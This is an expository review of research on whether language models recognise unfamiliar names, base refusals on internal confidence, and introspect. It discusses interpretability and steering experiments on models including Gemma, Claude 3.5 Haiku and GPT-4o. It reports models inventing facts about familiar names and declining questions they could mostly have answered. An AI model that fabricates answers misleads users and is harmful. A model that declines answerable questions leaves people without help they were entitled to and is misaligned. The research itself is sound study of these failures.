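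The researchers wanted features that worked for all four kinds of name, so they ranked each feature by its worst score. If the feature in the example scored 0.85 for players but 0.10 for cities, its ranking would be based on 0.10. They also excluded features that often activated on random text. The best features were in the middle layers of the network.

The top "known" feature in the smaller model activated on *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the top "unknown" feature activated on the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The made-up titles consist of ordinary words, so the "unknown" feature can't simply be detecting rare words and must depend on how the words are combined.

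### Making the model refuse or invent

To test whether the features affected behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. The model normally refused to answer some of them, but it refused nearly all when they strengthened the "unknown" feature. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce this feature.

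Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent facts. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer when the feature was strengthened. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers had found these features in the *base* model, which developers have not yet trained as an assistant or rewarded for declining anything. If the chat model had only learned to copy refusal phrases, there would be no reason for its base version to separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, or for the same features to affect refusals later. A better explanation is that the network learned to recognise names during pretraining, and assistant training then connected this ability to "I don't know".

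Telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones would be useful even to a model that only predicts text. If the model recognises a film, it can look up the director among its stored facts; otherwise it has to guess a plausible name. Ferrando and colleagues found evidence of this use in the parts of the network that fetch facts about a name and carry them to the end of the sentence. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced the attention these parts gave to the name, even when the name was famous.

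The argument from the base model has a gap. In pretraining text, people often say they have never heard of someone, and the model might have learned some link between obscure names and admissions of ignorance from these examples. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) also notes that there is still no conclusive evidence for the general idea that later training mostly reuses existing abilities. But even a link learned from text would involve more than copying a phrase, since the model would have to apply it to names that nobody had called obscure.

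### Refusal by default

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers described how recognition and refusal might fit together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a study on the company's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They traced which features contributed to the first word of a reply. When someone asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. When someone asked the same about Michael Jordan, it said "Basketball". They proposed this explanation:

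1. Any question in a chat activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. Any name activates "unknown name" features, which push in the same direction.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known" features switch on and suppress both groups.
4. With the push towards an apology gone, the model gives an answer.

So the model refuses by default, unless something stops it. Anthropic called this counter-intuitive, and without the chat format the model does the opposite. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Pickleball". The model also declines when it finds nothing familiar, without having to detect its own ignorance, much as people can say "no idea" at once about a town they have never heard of.

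To test this, the researchers switched on the "known" features in the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified".

However, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the changes usually had to be much larger than any that occurred naturally to have an effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

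The "can't answer" signal can also respond to things other than missing knowledge. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and then asked it for the square root of 27. It replied, "I don't know! That sounds like a big math problem for grown-ups." Without the instruction, it answered correctly. Playing a child had strengthened an "I don't know" feature, and the reply was true only of the child, since the model had the answer.

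### Familiar names and missing facts

If recognising a name switches off the refusal, a model should be most likely to make things up about people whose names are familiar but about whom it has little information. Anthropic's researchers found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one.

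Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them enough, the model refused to answer. Without this suppression, the model seems to have recognised the name, which stopped it from refusing, and then had to produce a title. Since Karpathy works on deep learning, a well-known deep learning paper was a reasonable guess.

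Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for the same problem across 12,293 factual questions. They divided a model's wrong answers into two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence. In the first kind, blocking changed the model's predictions a lot, so the answer had depended on something the model associated with the name. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two often appear together. In the second kind, such as a guess about the unknown Brenda Johnston, blocking made little difference, so the answer had little to do with the name.

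Given a guess about an unfamiliar name and a correct answer, a classifier reading Llama 3 8B's activations could pick out the guess about 93% of the time, where chance is 50%. This fell to 69% for wrong answers based on associations, such as the false statement about Obama, because their activations are very similar to those of correct answers.

This limits what training can do. When Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline instead of guessing about unfamiliar names, it declined 82% of new examples, but also 29.5% of the questions it had been getting right. When they trained it to decline questions it had answered wrongly because of associations, it declined only 33% of new ones. Most wrong answers in the study were guesses about unfamiliar names, but wrong answers based on associations rose from 1% of the model's answers about the least famous subjects to 14% of its answers about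 the most famous. People who ask chatbots mostly about famous subjects may therefore see these mistakes often.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat an unfamiliar name as familiar. According to *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), the recent models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of made-up names as belonging to a specific person.

### Is there a signal for single facts?

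Ferrando and colleagues sorted whole names into known and unknown, but models can often recall some facts about a subject and not others. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, built a similar dataset of 3,669 names. For about half of them, the smaller Gemma 2 model recalled at least one fact and failed on at least one other. They therefore labelled each fact separately and trained a classifier to predict whether the model could recall it, using the activations just before the answer. The classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 51% for guessing.

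This suggests that the network represents more than a name's familiarity. However, the researchers counted a fact as known if the right answer's tokens tended to be among the 500 the model rated most likely, and as forgotten if those tokens tended to be in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. A fact could therefore count as known even if the model rated the right director 400th and gave the wrong one. The labels also leave out many borderline facts, where self-assessment is hardest. And the classifier may have learned that some kinds of fact are easier than others.

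The signal persisted after small changes to the prompt. Accuracy was about 80% with quotation marks around the name and 79% after an irrelevant sentence about a cat. It fell to 76% when a question came before the statement, and to 65% when the prompt first gave other facts about the same name. Tamoyan and colleagues think the extra facts diluted the signal. Alternatively, the classifier may have relied partly on how familiar the name seemed, and the extra facts interfered with that.

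They also studied Pythia, a family of models trained only to predict text. The smallest, with 70 million weights, showed no signal. The classifier's advantage over guessing grew with size, reaching 12 percentage points in the largest model, which has 12 billion weights. In a medium-sized model, the signal appeared early in training. These results support the idea that pretraining alone can produce the signal. Size isn't the only factor, though, since the larger Gemma 2 model showed no clear improvement over the smaller one.

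### A signal that models may not use

Recognising names seems to be much easier than knowing facts. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names. Even in the smallest model, a classifier separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. It separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, so it wasn't relying on invented names looking odd.

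The models' answers were far worse. Brzezinka asked each model five times who each famous athlete was, and counted it as correct on an athlete only if all five answers were right. The smallest model was correct on none of the 42 athletes and the largest on 19. With more lenient marking, which didn't penalize answers for being cut short, the figures were 6 and 33. The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then added a championship the athlete had never won.

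The models also declined only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, though two-thirds of those answers were about obscure or invented people. A researcher reading the activations could have told which athletes were unfamiliar, but the models answered anyway. An internal state that tracks familiarity is therefore not enough for level 3, which also requires that the state cause the model to decline.

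When a model does decline, the cause may be something other than an unfamiliar name. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions. Some were about obscure facts that its training text probably contained, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The model got two-thirds of these wrong and refused none. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the questions of that kind named a year, so the model seems to have been responding to the date.

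Kazei also steered the model towards refusing. Its replies then reliably opened with words typical of a refusal, but only about a third went on to decline the question, and the rest returned to answering it. Forcing the model to begin with those words worked equally well. In Gemma 2 2B, the smaller model from the 2024 study, very strong steering produced full refusals 87% of the time, and weaker steering only 30% to 40%.

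This makes the earlier steering results a little less impressive. Ferrando and colleagues steered at about twice the strength of the model's normal activity and counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. Some of those refusals might have changed little more than the opening of the response. But they steered with a feature chosen for its response to unknown names, whereas Kazei looked for whatever separated refusals from wrong answers, so the two experiments may have affected different parts of the process.

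### Self-assessment or familiar words?

These results can be read as evidence that models have a primitive form of self-assessment. The features divide names by what a particular model can recall, and changing the features changes whether the model declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that models might have self-knowledge, though it may be specific to recalling facts. On this reading, the mistake about Karpathy is consistent with crude self-assessment, and people make similar errors when a question contains familiar numbers.

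This reading has to explain why the signal depends so little on the fact in question. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mechanism that recognises a name appears to operate separately from the ones that retrieve information about it. Recognition is usually a good guide to whether the model has the information, but the model can recognise a name and still lack the fact it needs. Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that recognition also helps control how much information a model retrieves. If so, the signal can't be a report of what the model found, and a model could use it to decline the right questions without introspection. Lindsey's later experiments on Claude test introspection more directly.

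The other reading is that the features only detect familiar words. A model would decline a question about Michael Batkin because it had rarely seen that combination of names, and it would need no information about its own knowledge. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) makes this more plausible. It tested five models and found that the facts they didn't know were nearly identical across model families. If most models are ignorant of the same obscure things, a detector for obscure things will work in any of them.

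But the same comparison found that models differed in which facts they knew. A detector for obscure things can't account for that difference, so this reading has to explain any signal that predicts which facts a particular model knows. Tamoyan and colleagues' classifier may be one such signal. Kazei provides another candidate by testing whether a model's activations predict its correct answers better than the text of the question does. For Qwen3-1.7B on Kazei's own questions, the activations improved on the text by at most about three percentage points. For Llama 3.2 3B on two sets of trivia questions, the improvement was 21 to 25 points.

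Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had confidently got wrong, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. That might explain the difference, though three models are too few to show it. The comparison also used text features such as length, keywords and dates. A model could do better than those features by detecting how famous each name was, without having any information about which facts it had stored.

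The two readings overlap more than they seem to, because a model learns names and facts from the same text. It has facts about most of the names it recognizes, so a familiarity detector alone will track its knowledge fairly well. The detector will do worst when a name's familiarity doesn't match how much the model has learned about the subject. For example, a question about an obscure charter issued by William the Conqueror contains one of the best-known names in medieval history, so a model that relied on the name would answer even if it had no facts about the charter.

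## Whether a model's confidence decides when it declines to answer

A model can detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer, as Bielik did with obscure athletes. Broersen, who denies that chatbots base what they say on what they know, thinks they all have a deeper version of this problem and that more training won't fix it.

The main example is chess. If you ask a chatbot for the rules, it recites them correctly, including obscure ones that many amateurs don't know. If you then play against it, it does fairly well until it suddenly makes an illegal move. Broersen argues that the model learned to state the rules from texts about chess and to play from records of games, and that nothing connects the two abilities. Its moves usually follow the rules it states because the people who wrote the texts and played the games knew the rules. With more training, its moves would follow the rules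 more often, but its knowledge of the rules still wouldn't cause them.

Broersen imagines training a model on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but contain only legal games, to show that what a model says about a task is independent of how it performs the task. The model would recite the wrong rules but play legally, and nothing in it would signal a conflict. Similarly, Broersen thinks that developers supply a chatbot's statements about its own abilities in the later stages of training, and that the model has no access to the abilities themselves. "That's outside my area" would then be true only if the developers happened to have taught the model correctly about its abilities.

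The thought experiment shows that learning to predict text can produce a system whose behaviour doesn't match its statements, but not that this always happens. In ordinary texts the rules of chess help to predict the next move, so a network might learn to use them. Broersen also concedes in a footnote that instructions in a prompt can guide what a chatbot does.

A model could fail to apply the rules of chess and still decline questions when it is unsure. Broersen offers a good test of whether behaviour is based on knowledge: if it is, different knowledge would most likely have led to different behaviour. Researchers at Google DeepMind have run a version of this test with confidence in place of knowledge.

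### Allowing GPT-4o to decline

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, adapted the opt-out tests that psychologists use with animals. They gave several models 1,000 obscure factual questions, each with four possible answers. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offered Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". (The answer is Sugeno.)

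In phase 1, the model had to pick one of the four options. The researchers' main measure of confidence was the probability the model gave to its choice, rescaled using a separate set of questions so that it roughly matched the model's accuracy. In phase 2, they asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. Because they had measured confidence in phase 1, the option to decline could not have influenced the measurement.

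GPT-4o, now an old model, got 63.7% of the questions right in phase 1. In phase 2 it declined to answer 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right.

The researchers then tried to predict which questions GPT-4o would decline, using its confidence and three rival explanations:

- **Difficulty:** how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled.
- **Retrievability:** how closely the question matched the Wikipedia text that a search for it brought up.
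- **Wording:** ten numbers that summarise the language of the question.

GPT-4o's confidence predicted whether it would decline a question much better than the question's wording did. On a common scale, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of difficulty, retrievability or the strongest of the ten numbers representing the question's wording. If GPT-4o had simply learned to decline certain kinds of question, wording should have been a good predictor.

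The fitted equation for confidence alone was:

log-odds of declining = 2.746 − 4.871 × confidence

By this equation, GPT-4o has a 69% chance of declining at 40% confidence and a 24% chance at 80% confidence. It is equally likely to answer or decline at about 56% confidence (2.746/4.871). Kumaran and colleagues report that this point is at about 77%, using a version of the equation that also included difficulty. That figure is doubtful, because adding difficulty barely improved the predictions and so should not have moved the point by about 20 percentage points.

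### How much confidence explains

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's choices far better than the other three predictors did, but still not very well. The researchers measured each predictor with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the predictor is useless and 1 if it predicts every choice perfectly. Confidence scored 0.106, difficulty 0.019, wording 0.017 and retrievability 0.005. All four together scored 0.139. Pseudo-R² tends to be low even for useful predictors, but a lot of GPT-4o's behaviour clearly depended on something other than these four predictors.

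The test of wording was also fairly weak. The ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in a general-purpose summary of each question's language. A habit of declining questions that ask for an exact date, for example, might depend mostly on the variation they missed. GPT-4o's results also don't hold for every model. For Gemma 3 27B, difficulty, retrievability and wording together scored 0.084, and adding confidence raised this by only 0.059.

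It is also unclear what, if anything, the models meant by declining. The prompt in phase 2 warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." Every question did have a correct option. A model that chose the fifth option might have been rejecting the other four rather than indicating uncertainty. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medieval charter doesn't usually supply four possible answers, so the model has to produce an answer before it can be unsure of it.

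The researchers tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out because it declined only 4% of the time. That was sensible for a study of what makes models decline, but it means the results describe models that decline readily when a prompt encourages them to, and many models in ordinary use don't.

### The questions GPT-4o declined

I estimate that GPT-4o could have answered about 60% of the declined questions correctly, though the published figures don't include this number. The estimate assumes that GPT-4o did equally well in both phases on the questions it chose to answer in phase 2. Out of 1,000 questions, it got 637 right in phase 1, when it had to answer all of them. In phase 2 it got 300 right and declined 566. Under that assumption, the other 337 questions it got right in phase 1 were among the 566 it later declined, and 337/566 is about 60%.

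The assumption can't be exactly right, because adding a fifth option changed some of the model's preferences. But the model still preferred its original choice to the other three real options 82% of the time, so the estimate is probably close.

GPT-4o would therefore have got about 60% of the declined questions right, compared with 69% of those it answered. Declining them lost 337 right answers and avoided 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. The same calculation suggests that DeepSeek, which declined 82% of the questions, could have got about 66% of them right.

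GPT-5-mini seems to have been much better at choosing which questions to decline in the test by Kalai and colleagues, but it had no answer options to guess from, so the two tests are not directly comparable. A model can base its refusals partly on confidence (level 3) and still be bad at refusing the right questions (level 2). GPT-4o's confidence was an imperfect guide, since a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 75% of the time. Its refusals also depended only loosely on that confidence.

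### Changing the model's confidence

So far this is a correlation, and Broersen could accept it. Confidence and declining might both depend on a third factor, such as how obscure the question looks. In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly by steering the model.

The researchers picked 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to the option of declining, and 25 on which it only slightly preferred it. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups did not differ in accuracy. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each group and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then added this direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 new questions.

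Gemma declined about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

Steering could have worked by changing how confident the model was or by changing how much confidence it needed before it would answer. Mediation analysis, a statistical method, attributed 67.1% of the effect to the first and 26.2% to the second.

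This is less informative than it sounds, since the researchers built the steering direction from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the fifth option. A direction that just meant "choose option 5" would have passed the same test. The mediation analysis has a similar problem, because it also counted a fall in the probability of option 5 as a rise in confidence. The model picks whichever option has the highest probability. A large enough change in this gap therefore automatically changes whether it declines, so it isn't surprising that most of the effect seemed to pass through the gap.

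In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) avoids much of this difficulty by steering a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, with directions taken from a phase in which nobody had mentioned declining. One direction came from the confidence the model stated in words, after removing whatever it shared with the probability of the answer. Steering towards low confidence along this direction made the model decline more often. Steering the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely declined. The experiment is better evidence that confidence affects the decision, because these directions can't simply have represented "choose to decline".

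Steering didn't make the original Gemma model much better at choosing which questions to answer. At the lowest confidence, it answered about a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the highest, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right.

### Telling the model how sure to be

In phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues asked the models to estimate privately their chance of being right, and to answer only if the estimate was above a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose. Its confidence from phase 1 still mattered about as much as the threshold, and adding it as a predictor alongside the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241.

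GPT-4o was not following the instruction literally, though. The researchers' fitted rule for the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline is roughly:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives GPT-4o a threshold of about 46%. A model that followed the instruction would always answer in that case, but GPT-4o declined half the time. Below about 54% confidence, the threshold is negative, which means that GPT-4o would usually decline even when told to answer if it was more than 0% sure. DeepSeek followed the instruction much more closely, with a threshold of about 76% at 80% confidence.

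With the original prompt, Gemma 3 27B declined less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Most of the paraphrases worked fairly well, so finding one that worked was not luck. Still, the result shows more about what Gemma can do with a suitable prompt than about what it normally does.

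Other models respond even less when they have to work out the threshold themselves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with the same kind of scoring rule as Kalai and colleagues, varying the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. Under this rule, a model should answer only if it is at least 50% confident when the penalty is 1 point, and at least 99% confident when it is 100 points. The models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, and telling them to use it when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

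Wang and colleagues then applied the right threshold for the models, declining whenever a model's stated confidence fell below it. On a set of very hard expert questions with penalties of at least 10, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's average, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. The models' stated confidence was therefore useful for deciding when to decline, but the models didn't use it that way, which Wang and colleagues call a disconnect between information and action. Their stated confidence was also too high, and all ten scores stayed below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

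These results support a weaker version of Broersen's claim, that models often fail to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek did partly use theirs when the prompt gave them a threshold as a percentage, so next-token prediction alone can't explain the failure. A model given a penalty instead has to take the extra step of converting it into a threshold, and a trained habit of guessing may also contribute.

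### First-order and second-order confidence

When GPT-4o gives Sugeno a much higher probability than Tanaka, that probability both produces the answer and serves as a measure of the model's confidence. Psychologists call this a first-order account, in which confidence is just the strength of the evidence behind the choice. In a second-order account, the speaker evaluates the choice through a partly separate process, which can use other clues and lead the speaker to conclude that the choice was wrong. Someone who clicks the wrong button and immediately realises the mistake has made a second-order judgement, because their doubt came from something other than what made them click.

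Kumaran and colleagues looked for something similar in their models. After phase 1, they showed each model the question and its own answer in a new prompt and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For all four models, these ratings helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. For GPT-4o, adding the ratings to the probabilities and the question features raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215.

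The ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer from GPT-4o had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 55% of the time, where 50% is chance. So the models' refusals depended partly on a kind of confidence that had little to do with accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this confidence comes from a second-order evaluation, but say their results don't establish this.

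The follow-up found the same pattern in eight models, four of which reason at length before answering. Kumaran asked each model to answer a question and state its confidence, then showed it the answer and asked whether to send it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence separated the answers the models sent from those they withheld better than it separated right answers from wrong ones, by an average of 16 percentage points. For the four models that don't reason first, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the probabilities. What remained still predicted which answers the models would withhold, but predicted which were wrong no better than chance.

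Kumaran concludes that stated confidence measures how ready a model is to stand by its answer. If a chatbot says it is 90% sure, that is better evidence that it will keep its answer than that the answer is right. People's confidence can also depend on things other than accuracy. For example, Yale's fame made people feel that they knew which state it is in. Nobody yet knows what has a similar effect on a language model's confidence.

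Post-training could also explain the link between stated confidence and declining. It may give a model a general tendency to sound cautious about certain answers, which could both lower its confidence rating and make it decline, without any separate evaluation. It is hard to tell from ratings and refusals alone whether such an evaluation takes place.

Kumaran trained a classifier to predict from Gemma 4's activations whether it would send or withhold an answer. The activations came from just after the model had answered, before it was given the chance to decline. Given one answer that the model would later send and one that it would withhold, the classifier distinguished them correctly about 94% of the time. A classifier trained to separate right answers from wrong ones reached only 66%. With activations from the end of the question, before the model had answered, the figures fell to 68%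 and 53%. Most of the information about whether the model would decline therefore appeared only after it had answered.

### Which text-patterns views survive

This last result is probably the best evidence against the idea that models decline because of how a question looks. A model could apply a list of topics to avoid, or of question types it usually answers badly, as soon as it had read the question. The activations at that point contain far more information than ten numbers about wording, yet they predicted the decision much less well. Together with GPT-4o's results, this makes it unlikely that such a list is the whole explanation for these models, though it may be part of it, especially for Gemma 3, where features of the question predicted refusals about as well as confidence did.

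Copying explains these results even less well. In phase 2, the models declined by printing the number 5, so they had no modest phrases to reproduce. Which questions they declined also depended on probabilities that the researchers had measured earlier.

A looser version of the text-patterns view is still possible. A model may have learned from text what a doubtful *answer* looks like, and may decline when its own answer looks like that. It would need to produce an answer first, as Gemma 4 did, but it might then judge that answer much as it would judge anyone else's. Kumaran and colleagues drew all their questions from one set of short factual ones, so they could not test whether this judgement becomes unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of question.

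The results are also consistent with the broadest version of the view, which covers anything a network learns from text. Supporters of the understanding-required view can accept them as well. A thermostat compares a temperature with a threshold without understanding either, and these experiments give little reason to think that a model which declines at low confidence understands what it is declining. The results are harder to reconcile with Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that a model's expressions of doubt are not signals of internal confidence, because stated confidence did reflect something internal, though it was not a very good guide to whether the model was right.

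Broersen could reply that confidence is different from knowledge. The steering experiments changed a model's confidence but not the facts it had learned, whereas the original test concerns what a model would do if it knew something different. Park and colleagues' small model comes closer to that test, because its reports of whether it knew the answer to a question about fictional events seemed to depend partly on whether the researchers had taught it the answer.

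## Whether models know more about themselves than an observer could

A chatbot could describe its limits correctly without any information about its own workings. Its training text includes a lot about language models, such as reports that they give references that don't exist and lack information about events after their training ended. A model that had learned this, and that it was a language model, could say that yesterday's election was outside its area. Anyone who had read the same reports could have given the same answer.

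Park and colleagues' small model could not have learned from any article which fictional events it had been trained on. But an observer with a list of those events could have predicted many of its replies. Researchers disagree about whether models have any source of information about themselves that observers lack, and about whether introspection requires such a source.

### A poem and a temperature setting

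Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a loose criterion under which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. It doesn't matter whether someone else could have worked out the same thing. They apply the criterion to two examples from Google's Gemini models that are now several generations old.

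In Comșa and Shanahan's first example, Gemini wrote a six-line poem about elephants and then described a creative process of brainstorming, picturing a family of elephants on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not read anything aloud, and this version did no drafting before it replied. They conclude that Gemini was imitating the way human writers describe their work, so they don't count the description as introspection.

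The second example is about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. The user can set it for each conversation, so a model can't have learned the current value in training. The network also has no direct access to it. At a low temperature, Gemini described its recent responses as consistent and focused, and concluded that its temperature was relatively low. At a high temperature, it wrote muddled prose and denied having the setting. Comșa and Shanahan accept the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature had affected the text and the text had led to the answer.

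In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this is too generous. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you are asleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up. If you then say you have a fever, your report is accurate and the fever helped cause it, but you only read a thermometer, which anyone could have done.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

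Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives a model more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. They limit the outsider's computation because researchers can, in principle, read every number inside a network. A model could still introspect if it could easily report something that researchers would need a lot of computation to find.

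They then repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and judged whether its own temperature setting was high or low. They asked for a "factual" sentence in some prompts and a "crazy" one in others. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models judged the same sentences as accurately as the models that had written them, but neither group did better than chance.

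The result counts against Comșa and Shanahan's example, but temperature is an odd thing to expect a model to know. It takes effect only at the last step, when the system uses the network's output to choose a word. A model's knowledge of medieval charters is in the network itself, so the model might have better access to that.

The stricter criterion also has the strange consequence that a model would stop introspecting if someone invented a way to read the same information from its activations using little computation, although nothing inside the model had changed. This doesn't matter much to Song and colleagues, who want to know when asking a model is better than using an outside evaluator, but it matters more for understanding what happens inside the model when it says "that's outside my area".

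### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with other models' predictions of it. A model had to predict a property of its reply to a prompt, such as the second character, without first writing the reply. The researchers trained this model and a second one on the same 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested how well each predicted the first model's replies to new kinds of prompts. Since both had the same evidence, if the first model did better, it presumably had another source of information.

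Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. A lack of ability doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower score, because it predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly only 36.6% of the time. Extra training didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

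In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies, but didn't train it on any questions about its new behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only been repeating stored facts about itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

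Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by simulating itself, starting to compute its reply internally and then reading off the second character. That would explain why the models failed when the reply was long, for example when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's hints or challenges (74.5% against 76.5%). Self-simulation could help with abstention, since a model could start computing an answer and decline if its confidence was low.

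Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise the possibility that a model predicts itself best only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. They needed nearly identical models to separate similarity from introspection, so some of the 21 open models they tested differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

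One study measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. It compared the probabilities the model gave to two nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical, and it asked the model which sentence was better English or whether a sentence was acceptable. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its stated judgements should match them better than they match a very similar model's, but they didn't. The more alike two models were, the better one's judgements matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model didn't improve the match any further. An experiment on predicting the next word also found no evidence that models have special access to their own probabilities.

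The models judged grammar well by both methods, but the results of the two methods agreed only weakly. A model could similarly make true statements about its limits from general knowledge, without using the signals in its own network.

Song and colleagues' grammar study doesn't refute *Looking Inward*, because it used models that weren't trained to predict themselves. Training may give models a kind of access to themselves that they otherwise lack, though not reliably. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training two models with about 8 billion weights each on claims about their own behaviour. When each model was trained on the other's behaviour instead, it predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations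 from other models, even stronger ones.

### Predicting one's own mistakes

Knowing that a question is too hard is more like predicting whether an answer will be correct than predicting its second character. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each model would answer exam questions correctly, without showing them the answers. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2%. When shown the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because it knew more about the subjects.

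Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether they are right. The two percentages are weak evidence for this. Llama got about 78% of the questions right, so a program that always predicted success would have scored as well. The percentages therefore don't show that either model had learned which questions Llama would miss.

Comparisons like this have another problem: models tend to fail on the same questions, so an outside model can use its own difficulties to predict another's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this problem in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or a different model's activations for the same question. Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave little or no consistent advantage.

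But any two of the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations predicted whether it was right better than the other model's activations did, for all three models and all three sets of factual questions.

The advantage was small, at 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points for the original three models in a version of the test that included a larger fourth one. The test measured how often the classifier rated a question the model got right above one it got wrong. There was no advantage on maths problems. A possible explanation is that the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem, while whether a model can recall who choreographed a ballet depends on what that model happened to learn.

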